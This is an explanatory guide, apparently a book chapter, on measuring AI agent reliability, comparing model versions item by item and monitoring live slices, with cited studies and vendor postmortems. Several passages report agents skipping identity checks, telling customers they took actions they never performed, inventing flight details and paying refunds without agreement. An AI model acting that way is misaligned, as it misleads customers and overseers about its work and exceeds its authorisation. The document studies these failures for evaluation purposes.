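Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, built a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model to check each trajectory against them. They applied it to 424 customer-service runs by three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 58 runs with a perfect outcome score, and 48 of them (83 percent) broke at least one rule.

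Many of the violations were minor. In one perfect run, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate flights, but the tool flagged its remark that the customer's itinerary "now makes more sense". The most common violation, writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, accounted for 449 of the 723 violations in all of Claude's runs. This rarely hurts a customer, but skipping authentication can. Only o4-mini skipped it, changing accounts without verifying identity in seven instances, even though it had the highest overall compliance score of the three models.

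Cao and colleagues used a narrower set of checks. A successful run counted only if it also passed six yes-or-no tests:

- The agent's actions followed the policy.
- Its statements about the policy were true.
- It did what it told the customer it had done.
- It reported data such as prices correctly.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

| Retail tasks | Success | Success with all six checks | pass^4 | pass^4 with all six checks |
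| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |

Across retail and airline tasks, 27 to 78 percent of successes failed at least one check, depending on the model. Mistral scores 7 points higher than Kimi on outcomes alone, but 11 points lower once the checks are applied.

GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own, which could have favoured it. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that it rejected and agreed with about 95 percent of its decisions. This means the judge wrongly rejected about 2 of the GPT-5 agent's roughly 90 sound successes, far too few to explain the drop in the agent's airline pass^4 from 44 to 18 percent. The researchers did not review the accepted runs in the same way, so the judge may also have missed some violations.

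The violations differed by model. After a customer confirmed an action, GPT-5 sometimes agreed to take it but never called the tool. Kimi mostly misstated or broke the policy, while Mistral often got refund amounts wrong or made up flight details. A developer could catch GPT-5's fault by comparing the actions it agreed to with its tool calls, but that check would catch few of Kimi's violations.

All six checks count equally, so misquoting a rule disqualifies a run just as making an unauthorised payment does. The retailer should decide which rules are absolute, such as verifying identity before paying, and report breaches of the others separately.

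Ordinary code can check many of the absolute rules, because the log records each tool call and its time. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) uses logged events to locate where a run went wrong, and *GroundEval* (2026) scores matters such as access rights with fixed rules. Neither needs a model as judge. It is harder to check with code whether the agent described the refund policy accurately, and a model judge may be the only affordable option for that.

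### Success by path

Once the team has logs of repeated runs, it can score each kind of path as a slice. The checklist in *HINTBench* (2026) suggests what to look for, including skipped checks before an irreversible action, missing confirmation, steps in the wrong order and reporting success after a tool returns an error.

Suppose the retailer runs 40 refund tasks five times each and sorts the 200 runs as follows. Any run with a tool error goes in the third row, whatever else happened, so the rows do not overlap.

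| Path taken | Runs | Right final state | Right final state and all required steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checked identity and order, got agreement, paid | 110 | 106 (96%) | 106 (96%) |
| Paid without getting agreement | 30 | 28 (93%) | 0 (0%) |
| Met a tool error and continued | 20 | 14 (70%) | 12 (60%) |
| Handed over to a person | 16 | 10 (63%) | 9 (56%) |
| Refused | 24 | 20 (83%) | 11 (46%) |
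| All runs | 200 | 178 (89%) | 138 (69%) |

Paying without agreement looks almost as good as following the whole procedure if you check only the final state. Such payments account for 28 of the 40 runs that reached the right result improperly (last column). In another 9, the agent refused without looking up the order, so it was right only by luck.

The hand-off row shows that 6 of the 16 hand-offs were wrong, but not how many hand-offs the agent failed to make. Suppose four tasks, each run five times, required a hand-off to a person. The agent handed over correctly in only 10 of those 20 runs, and the other 10 are counted as failures in other rows. To see these missed hand-offs together, the team needs a second table that groups runs by what the task required (payment, refusal or hand-off), much like the confusion table for a router.

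Recovery rates depend on which errors occur, so it is best to inject the same faults for every agent. *OrchestraBench* (Chen et al.) injected five kinds of fault into a chain of sums that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to complete, with 30 runs for each kind. The model recovered from every failed tool call by doing the sum itself, and from 30 percent of ambiguous instructions. It never recovered from corrupted context, conflicting results from other agents, or a step taken too early, and automatic retries did not help because the fault was still there. The average recovery rate was 26 percent, but a test with only tool faults would have given 100 percent. When the same sums were presented as a loan application, recovery from tool faults fell to 70 percent, so the retailer should inject faults into its own tasks.

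A low score for a path does not prove that the path causes failures, because agents may take long paths mainly on hard tasks. Comparing different runs of the same task removes most of that bias. If runs that look up the order first succeed more often than runs that don't, a developer can instruct the agent to do so and test whether the score rises.

### When different paths are equally good

Checking an agent's path can fail a correct run, because two agents, or two runs, can solve a task correctly in different ways. For example, an agent handling a refund can look up the order before or after asking the customer's reason. *T1-Bench* (2026) passes a run only if the agent makes every tool call in a reference solution and gets the same outputs. Under that rule, an agent that found the order through the customer's email address could fail because the reference solution used the order number.

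The Princeton figures support the objection. The most accurate of the 15 agents usually reached the same result, but by varied routes. Its outcome consistency was the second-highest, at 0.85, while its score for repeating actions in the same order was the second-lowest, at 0.63. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied paths can help an agent get around obstacles, and suggest leaving path consistency out of the score where flexibility matters. However, they caution that varied paths are harder to audit.

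Checking a run against a plan predicted by a model has a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues' tool also predicts the steps a task should need and marks down runs that depart from them. In the cancelled-flights example, it penalised the agent for not fetching the reservations again afterwards. Fetching them again may be sensible, but that requirement came from the predicted plan. Final-state checks can also be too narrow. Cao and colleagues found tasks whose definitions left out a legitimate solution, so the database check failed agents that used it.

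The retailer can avoid most of this by testing only for a few required steps and their order. For example, the rule "Verify identity before any payment" allows any number of look-ups in any sequence. Each rule should come from the written policy, and the team should try it on several runs that experienced staff consider good. If one of those runs breaks the rule, either the rule is too strict or the staff have been skipping a step too.

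## Comparing two versions item by item

Vendors retire old models, so the retailer will sometimes have to replace the one behind its assistant. A new model that scores 2 points higher on the retailer's 1,000 benchmark messages can get 100 messages right that the old model got wrong, but also get 80 wrong that the old model got right, as in the earlier example of cancellation.

The team runs the two versions on the same items, with the same instructions, tools and scoring, and counts the gains and losses separately. The share of items whose result changed in either direction is called churn, and here it is 18 percent.

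*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports both counts for successive revisions of a prompt, and traces this kind of paired comparison to a test McNemar published in 1947. The test ignores the 820 items that stayed the same and checks whether the other 180 split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Coin tosses give a split at least as uneven as 100 to 80 about 16 percent of the time, so the 2-point gain could be luck. The test covers only the net gain, so it can't show whether any of the 80 losses is real.

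The same comparison works for any other change. *RAGFlip* (2026) applies it to replacing a retriever, the component that finds documents for a model to read. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) describes a test that reversed the order of the answer options in 1,700 questions. GPT-6.1-sol's answers changed from wrong to right on 62 questions and from right to wrong on 56, so its score rose by 6 questions. On another 52, it switched from one wrong answer to another. A new version of a router can also replace one wrong destination with another, such as by sending a fraud report to orders when the old version sent it to refunds. Neither accuracy nor a count of gains and losses would show that change.

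### Why one run per item is not enough

Suppose the old and new versions of a model each have a 60 percent chance of getting a message right. With one run of each, the message has a 24 percent chance of looking like a loss and the same chance of looking like a gain.

A control run shows how many items to expect to switch between right and wrong from noise alone. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that moving the date in a model's standing instructions by one day, with nothing else changed, switched a median of 4.3 percent of items. Changing only the batch size, the number of requests a computer processes together, switched nearly as many, 4.2 percent. Larger differences between plausible dates switched 6.6 percent.

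The team can run each item several times on both versions and compare the success rates. The same runs provide pass^k for each version. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each on small open models. Llama 3.1's average accuracy was 1.6 points higher than Llama 3's, but it did reliably better on 11.0 percent of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3 percent. A single run of each version, with randomness turned off, missed 42 percent of those reliable changes (179 of 425), and about a quarter of the changes it did show were not reliable.

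The 42 percent is a rough figure, because Cacioli counted a change of two runs in ten as reliable. A question with a 50 percent success rate on both versions would show a change that large about half the time by chance, so some of the 425 changes are probably noise. A later study of larger models used a stricter standard and got a similar result.

### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public benchmark items. The items were 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad mathematics problems from Omni-MATH hard, and 300 instruction-following prompts from IFBench. Each model answered every item 50 times with the same settings, for 135,000 responses in total.

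For each upgrade and benchmark, they classified the items as follows:

1. Count the successes in 50 runs of the old version and 50 of the new one.
2. Apply Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least that extreme if both versions had the same success rate.
3. Correct for testing many items, with a false discovery rate of 5 percent.
4. Call the item reliably better or worse if it passes the corrected test and its success rate changed by at least 20 points.
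5. Call it practically equivalent if the 95 percent confidence interval for the change lies entirely within 20 points of zero. Any other item is inconclusive.

For example, an item that falls from 46 successes in 50 runs to 30 has a p-value below 0.001 and would normally count as reliably worse. One that falls from 46 to 44 is practically equivalent. One that falls from 46 to 41 is inconclusive, because 50 runs are too few to classify a 10-point loss on a single item.

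Xu and Wu then used a permutation null to check how many changes this procedure would report if the versions were identical. For each item, they pooled the 100 marks, split them at random into two groups of 50, and classified the item again. They repeated this process 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of the share of changed items was zero for every upgrade and benchmark.

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
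| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
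| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every row contains both gains and losses. On Omni-MATH hard, the average rose 7.3 points, but the new version did reliably worse on 6 percent of the problems. On IFBench, the average rose 1.9 points, and the new version did reliably better on 34 prompts and reliably worse on 25. A company that upgraded whenever the average rose would have accepted six of these nine changes, and in each of the six, the new version did reliably worse on between 4.4 and 8.3 percent of the items.

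Changes can also cancel out over two upgrades. On Omni-MATH hard, results changed reliably on 23 percent of the problems between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and on 24 percent between GPT-5.5 and Sol, but on only 15 percent between GPT-5.4 and Sol. A company that skips a version should therefore compare the two versions it is moving between.

When Xu and Wu compared one randomly chosen run per item from each version, 51 percent of the 457 reliable changes did not show up. Of the 175 items that appeared to get worse, only 87 were reliably worse, and 8 were reliably better.

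Finding zero flagged items in the permutation test is weak evidence, because a test with a 5 percent false-discovery limit rarely flags anything when no item has changed. When some items have changed, up to about 5 percent of those flagged may be false alarms, or roughly 23 of the 457. Shuffling also can't distinguish the effect of a new model from that of a change in the vendor's servers. Xu and Wu tested the three models one after another over two weeks, and mixing the runs of different versions would have been safer.

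The percentages probably overstate what most companies would see. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks because the models succeeded on some runs and failed on others. They rejected MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, because only 2 of 30 sampled questions gave such mixed results. An assistant that handles nearly all its messages correctly every time has fewer items whose results can easily change.

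### When the loss is only in the format

Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on IFBench under strict scoring, which checks each response exactly as the model wrote it. Under loose scoring, which first removes some common formatting, Sol scored only 0.04 points lower.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced strict and loose scoring for an earlier benchmark. An email that had to end with a particular phrase could fail the strict check because the model put the phrase in bold. The loose check tries eight versions of the response, produced by removing asterisks, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these, and passes the response if any version follows the instruction. IFBench uses the same principle.

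GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored about 69.8 percent under loose scoring, but under strict scoring GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 percent and Sol scored 60.7 percent. So Sol followed about as many instructions as GPT-5.5 but more often added something around the result that broke the exact requirement.

Whether that matters depends on who or what reads the output. If the retailer's router starts a JSON record with "Sure, here it is:", the software can't read the record and the customer's message isn't routed, so strict scoring is right for that component. A customer who sees the same words above a correct answer about opening hours isn't affected. If the retailer adds code to strip such lines, it should test the new version with that code in place, because the loss may disappear.

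Loose scores can't simply replace strict ones, because a response over a word limit may pass the loose check if removing its first line makes it short enough. The 0.04 points is a net figure, so gains on some prompts could be offsetting losses on others. Xu and Wu published all the responses, so anyone can rescore them item by item.

### Adding text that should not matter

Unlike an upgrade, irrelevant text is not supposed to change a model's answers. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. They ran each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts.

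For each question, let *d*ᵢ be the success rate with the text minus the success rate without it. They define two measures:

instability = (|*d*₁| + |*d*₂| + … + |*d*ₙ|) / *n*

worst-tail degradation = −(the average of *d*ᵢ over the tenth of questions with the lowest *d*ᵢ)

Instability counts gains and losses alike, so they can't cancel out. Worst-tail degradation measures how much accuracy fell on the questions with the largest drops. If accuracy falls 40 points on 10 of 100 questions, rises 40 points on another 10 and stays the same on the rest, the average change is zero, instability is 8 points and worst-tail degradation is 40 points.

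Both measures come out above zero even if the extra text has no effect. Success rates from 20 runs vary by chance, any variation counts toward instability, and the worst tenth always includes some questions whose scores fell by chance. To correct for this, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples from the runs without extra text to stand in for both conditions. They computed the two measures on these simulated comparisons and subtracted the averages from the real results. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the observed worst-tail degradation was 36.8 points and the noise was 10.6, which leaves 26.2.

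The table gives some of the corrected results on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points except for the first column of figures.

| Model | Accuracy without the text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
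| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's average did not change, but its accuracy on the worst tenth of the questions fell by nearly 20 points. Gemini's accuracy on its worst tenth fell by 17.6 points even though its average rose.

The researchers acknowledge that subtracting the noise is only an approximate correction. They also tried a cleaner method, using half the runs to choose the worst tenth and the other half to measure it. This method gave a loss of 29.0 points for GPT-5.4, with an interval of about 20 to 38, so the correction does not explain the large loss.

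The affected questions differ from model to model but are fairly stable within each model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00. Noise alone can't explain this, because the correlation between two halves of the same model's runs averaged 0.73. The retailer therefore can't use one model's results to decide which messages to check on another.

Made-up words are an artificial test, but web pages and earlier unrelated questions also caused instability. Letting GPT-5.4 reason briefly before answering sharply reduced the instability, although some large losses remained even at high effort. The main results exclude reasoning where possible, so they probably overstate the problem for a model that reasons. The retailer could run a similar test by placing a finished conversation about opening hours before each fraud report and refund request.

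### Spending fewer runs

These studies require a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues needed 67,600 answers from each model, and the GPT study used about 230 million tokens. A team whose agent takes several minutes per task cannot run every task 50 times.

Five runs per task are enough for some purposes. In *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, the data company Toloka reports a test in which each model attempted 711 business tasks five times each, such as updating a customer's record or paying a refund. Sol's success rate was 3.7 points lower than GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning setting, with a confidence interval of 1.8 to 5.7. Public leaderboards could not have shown a loss of that size, because across 17 other models, Toloka's scores typically differed by about 9 points from what a public index would predict.

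Toloka also counted strong flips, which are tasks that one version passed at least four times out of five and the other passed at most once. Across four comparisons of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 models, it found 123 strong flips for the worse and 30 for the better. Noise should produce about equal numbers in both directions, so it probably accounts for no more than about 30 of the 123. But Toloka tested GPT-5.5 in April and May and the newer models in July, so it can't rule out changes in the vendor's servers as a cause.

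Five runs are too few to prove that a particular item got worse. Under Fisher's test, even a fall from five successes to none has a p-value of 0.008. With 500 items, such a fall passes the false-discovery correction only when about 80 items have results that extreme. Cacioli suggests three runs per item can be enough, based on how consistently repeated runs separate easy questions from hard ones. But with three runs, even a fall from three successes to none has a p-value of 0.10, so no item could count as changed under Fisher's test.

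A two-stage test is a reasonable compromise. The retailer could run all 1,000 messages five times on each version and select those with at least two fewer successes on the new one. It would then run those messages another 50 times on each version and classify them using the new runs alone. If 60 messages reach the second stage, the test takes 16,000 runs instead of 100,000. The first stage would catch 81 percent of messages whose success rate fell from 100 to 50 percent, but only 47 percent of those whose rate fell from 100 to 70 percent. Fraud reports and other business-critical messages should therefore go straight to the 50 runs on each version.

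Testing fewer items saves money too, but a subset that reproduces the average may miss the losses. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied a data-analysis agent at Meta whose 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. By choosing each question based on the agent's earlier answers, they could estimate the full score to within about 1 point on average from only 200 questions. They measured how well the subset recovered scores and rankings, which doesn't show whether it would reveal losses on the other 319 questions. They also tried reusing old results for questions that the agent almost always passed or failed. That is risky when testing an upgrade, because the new version may fail questions the old one always passed, and reused results would hide those losses.

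*CASPER* instead uses a limited testing budget to look for losses. It runs a few representative items from each slice on the new version, looks for changes in how the agent works, and ranks the slices by how likely the new version is to do worse on them. The team then tests the highest-ranked slices in full. On software-repair tasks, this found the affected slices sooner than testing in random order. The method needs detailed logs of the agent's steps, and it could still miss a loss confined to a few unusual items.

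### Do the losses have anything in common?

A manager might reasonably ask why an item-by-item comparison matters if the losses follow no pattern. If the new version fails on 40 assorted messages that the old one got right, but succeeds on 60 that the old one got wrong, more customers get the right answer, and developers have no particular fault to repair.

That argument is sound when every error does about the same harm and customers rarely repeat a request. It is weaker for a business customer who submits the same kind of order every morning. If that order is one of the 40, it will now fail every day, and gains elsewhere don't help that customer. The argument also depends on someone having looked for a pattern, and topic labels may not be enough to find one.

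Toloka's strong flips came from six industries, but many had similar causes. Language models reviewed the records of all 123 that got worse. In about a third, the agent did more than it should have, for instance by opening a duplicate ticket. In a quarter, it wrote a wrong value. One agent correctly worked out a refund of $662 and then paid $697. In only three or four cases did the agent fail to find information. The reviewers knew which model was which and how each run had scored, so the exact shares are uncertain, but a developer could still act on a finding like "creates duplicate tickets".

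To check whether losses are concentrated in one slice, the retailer can compare the number of losses in each slice with the number expected by chance. Suppose the old version usually gets 956 of the 1,000 messages right, including 72 refund requests, and 40 of the 956 become reliably worse. If the losses were scattered at random, about 3 of them would be refund requests. The probability of 8 or more by chance is about 1 percent, or roughly 4 percent after allowing for the comparison being made in all four main slices. Finding 8 would therefore be enough reason to collect fresh refund requests and test both versions on them.

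The calculation leaves out the 44 messages that the old version usually got wrong, because the new version has little room to do worse on them. Including them would make any slice where the old version did well look prone to losses. The retailer should also count the gains in each slice. Eight losses and nine gains on refunds would suggest unstable answers, while eight losses and no gains would suggest that the new version is worse at refunds.

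Cacioli found that Llama 3.1 improved on balance in law, economics and psychology, but in physics it had only about two reliable gains for every three losses. Qwen 3 gained in physics and lost in law. In the GPT study, accuracy on medical questions fell by 3.2 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while accuracy on SuperGPQA as a whole rose by 2.3 points. But there were only 57 medical questions, so two going from always right to always wrong would be enough to cause the fall.

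If the losses share no slice, a company can try to predict which requests the new version will get wrong and send those to the old one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested this on small open models. The old version's lack of confidence predicted losses fairly well on MMLU-Pro, but was close to chance on a set of programming tasks. No signal worked across all the benchmarks and upgrades. Sending the 10 percent of requests judged riskiest to the old version repaired some losses but also gave up some of the new version's gains. Only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear net benefit, of about 3 in 164 programming tasks.

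## Watching slices in live traffic

A version that does well on every test item can still fail some customers after release, because live traffic contains slices that the test set lacks. Test requests usually come from one program, start a new conversation and run on the team's test servers. Customers use old versions of the app, return to conversations after a break, and reach servers with different chips or settings. Some use the product in ways nobody planned for. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three NIST workshops and 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They point out that most evaluations before release are done in controlled settings that leave out such conditions.

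Ordinary software monitoring tracks error rates, response times and uptime, which show whether the system answered but not whether the answer was right. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that a system can pass all three checks while giving systematically wrong answers to one group of users, and classes 53 percent of verifiable public incidents as silent. Uptime figures may also be averages. OpenAI's availability figures combine all customer tiers, models and types of error, according to a notice on its public status page *Elevated error rates for GPT 5.5 in Codex*.

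### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | In effect | Slice affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sessions on the default setting, with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 |
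| Earlier reasoning deleted from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour, with the same two models |
| Length limit added to the standing instructions | April 16 to April 20 | Sessions with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 |

Two of the faults overlapped for 12 days, and none was active for most of the week before April 16. A programmer who set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until the third change, while another might have had trouble for five weeks. Together, the complaints looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Initially, neither staff use of the product nor Anthropic's evaluations reproduced the problems.

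Anthropic lowered the default effort setting to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen, and in its tests medium effort was only slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Most users kept the new default, but enough users objected that the company reversed it.

The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that the reasons for earlier edits remain available to the model. When a user returned after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper and faster. Instead, it deleted reasoning again on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

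That bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and daily use by staff. A test that starts a new session and finishes within the hour cannot trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The fix came in a new version of the program, so people who had not updated probably had the bug for longer.

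The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The same drop in two models is less likely to be luck than a single bad result among many evaluations. Anthropic removed the length instruction at once.

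The company now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever the instructions change. Changes that might make the model less capable will also get a trial period and a gradual release.

### Misrouted requests in 2025

Anthropic had a similar problem the summer before. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run the company's models. The first, on August 5, sent about 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much longer input limit. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread traffic over its servers sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31.

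The share also depended on where customers bought the service. It peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's. The two other faults, introduced in late August, both arose on Google's TPU chips but affected different but overlapping sets of models. One of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also tried changes on small groups first, but concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. It now intends to run quality evaluations continuously on the live system.

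That helps only if the test items reach the faulty part. At the 0.8 percent rate, about four of 500 items sent through the live system would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if the model had failed all four because of it, the score would have dropped by less than a point. A team that sends the whole set to each group of servers in turn gets a separate score for each group, so a bad group's failures are not averaged with the other groups' results.

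### Share of requests and share of users

Anthropic's status page notice *Model output quality* (2025) reported that the fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. But about 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code during the incident had at least one message misrouted. Both can be true because one person sends many requests.

If each request has an independent probability *p* of going wrong and a user sends *m* of them, the probability that the user gets at least one bad reply is

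1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

With *p* at 0.8 percent, 45 requests bring this to 30 percent. A programmer can easily send that many in a few days.

But the requests were not independent. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages were likely to go there too. As a result, fewer users got bad replies, but each of them got more. The table shows this for 1,000 users who send 50 requests each, when 1 percent of all requests (500) get a bad reply.

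| When the system picks a server | Users with a bad reply | Bad replies per affected user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For every request | 395 (40%) | 1.3 |
| Once per conversation of ten requests | 49 (5%) | 10 |
| Once per user | 10 (1%) | 50 |

The share of requests is 1 percent in every row. In the first row, many people have a small annoyance that they may not notice. In the last row, the product does not work for ten customers, and their complaints are valid even though 99 percent of users see nothing wrong. Anthropic published the 30 percent figure but not how many bad replies those users received, so it is hard to say which row its incident resembled most.

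The retailer should therefore count affected customers as well as affected messages, and how many customers got several bad replies in a row. The share of customers affected grows with the length of the period measured, so two shares are comparable only if they cover equally long periods.

### The broken switch at the GPT-5 launch

A fault in a router can make a good model look bad. Goldman (2025) explains in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that GPT-5, when OpenAI launched it in ChatGPT in August 2025, was a group of models behind a router, which passed harder questions to a version that reasons at length before answering. Many users assumed it was a single model.

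GPT-5's benchmark scores were strong, but users posted examples of its simple mistakes in mathematics and geography. On August 8, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the previous day the "autoswitcher", or router, had been out of action for "a chunk of the day", so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (Axios, 2025) reports that some queries had not reached the reasoning model. Altman did not say how many. He also said that OpenAI was adjusting how the router chooses between models, so the outage may not explain every poor answer.

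A benchmark that calls the reasoning model directly bypasses the router, so its score would have been the same that day. The easiest way to catch such a fault is to track the share of requests that each route receives. Nobody has to grade any answers, and if a route that normally gets a fifth of the traffic suddenly gets none, the drop is obvious within minutes.

Planned changes will set off the same alarm. For example, Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* that OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users to the reasoning model in December 2025. Keeping a record of releases next to the charts helps people recognize planned changes without an investigation.

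### Logging the conditions of each request

A team can score a slice of live traffic only if it recorded which requests belong to that slice. For every message, the retailer should log the route, the versions of the model, instructions and app, the customer's language, the number of earlier messages, the time since the last one, and any tool errors. If the retailer runs its own servers, it should also log which server answered. If it rents a model, it usually can't see which server answered, but it can log the platform, the region and the time.

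These details are often stored in different places. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that logs were scattered across many components. If every component records the same unique identifier for a request, the logs for that request can be joined later.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI used such records to investigate complaints about Codex, its programming agent. Users reported a decline that the team did not see in its main product metrics or its own use. The team used statistical models to relate hourly user retention to the model, app version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and customer plan. It also ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Both methods gave weak evidence of slightly worse results on some older machines, which the team took out of service. A separate bug had made the agent switch languages mid-answer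 in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions.

The team found no single large cause, but one of the smaller causes was a change in the mix of traffic. Codex replaces the conversation with a summary when a session grows too long, and evaluations confirmed that its work gets worse with each summary in a session. A growing share of sessions were using this feature, which can lower the average even if the agent performs as well as before on both long and short sessions.

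### Scoring samples and setting alerts

Suppose a retailer receives 10,000 messages a week and grades its assistant's replies to a random 1,000 of them. The assistant is normally right 95 percent of the time on every slice. Then an update lowers its accuracy to 75 percent on resumed conversations, which are 6 percent of traffic.

Overall accuracy falls by 1.2 points, so the team can expect about 938 right answers in its sample of 1,000 messages instead of 950. Luck alone produces a week that bad about one time in 20, so the total is only weak evidence of a drop. But about 60 of the messages come from resumed conversations, and there the team can expect 15 errors instead of 3, which is strong evidence. Checking this slice requires no extra marking, only a log of which conversations were resumed.

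With many slices, one will look bad by chance, so each slice alert needs a stricter limit than an alert on the total. If the resumed slice triggers an alert only at 9 or more errors in 60, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.3 percent a week. Twenty slices with that rate produce about three false alarms a year. The fault above would still trigger the alert in its first full week 98 percent of the time.

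The team should mark at least, say, 60 messages from each of the smallest slices and reweight the total. It also needs to choose a baseline for each week's scores. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) describes two options, the previous period and a fixed starting point. A slice that loses half a point every week never looks alarming compared with the week before, but after 20 weeks it is 10 points below where it started.

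An alert only shows where to look. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) stresses that detecting a shift does not establish its cause or consequences, and lists detailed investigation of a slice by a person as a separate technique.

### Releasing a change gradually

Before customers see a new version, it can run in what AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* calls production-shadow mode. Usually, the new version receives copies of live requests while customers still get the old version's replies. This tests the new version on real wording and session states without risk to anyone. It works less well for agents, because the shadow version must not actually pay refunds, and the customer's next message responds to the old version's reply.

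The next step is to give the new version to a small share of customers and compare them with similar customers on the old one over the same days. Assigning versions by customer rather than by message keeps a conversation from changing versions halfway through.

The trial has to last long enough to include conditions that take time to arise. A session can't reach an hour of idleness within the first hour of a release, and the retailer's resumed conversations begin only after a day's absence. The trial also has to be large enough. With 5 percent of customers on the new version, the retailer would see about 500 messages a week from them, including about 30 in resumed conversations. If staff mark all 30 and treat 6 or more errors as an alarm, they have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95 to 75 percent.

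### When staff may not read the conversations

Checking live answers usually means reading what customers wrote, and there are good reasons to restrict that. During the 2025 incident, Anthropic's privacy rules limited when engineers could look at conversations, particularly ones users had not reported. The rules protected users but also kept engineers from seeing the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs.

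Tools that summarise conversations without showing them can miss small slices. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system, which groups conversations by subject and shows analysts only a summary of each group. To protect individuals, it discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives the example of discarding groups with fewer than 50 chats. Under such a rule, a new scam that brings the retailer ten messages a week would stay hidden for the first month.

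Without anyone reading conversations, the retailer can count hand-offs to staff, tool errors, very short replies and customers who ask the same thing twice in each slice. An automatic grader can mark answers and report only the totals, though someone still has to check its marks against human marks on conversations that customers have agreed to share. The retailer can also use invented test messages, which raise no privacy problem.

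### Complaints as evidence

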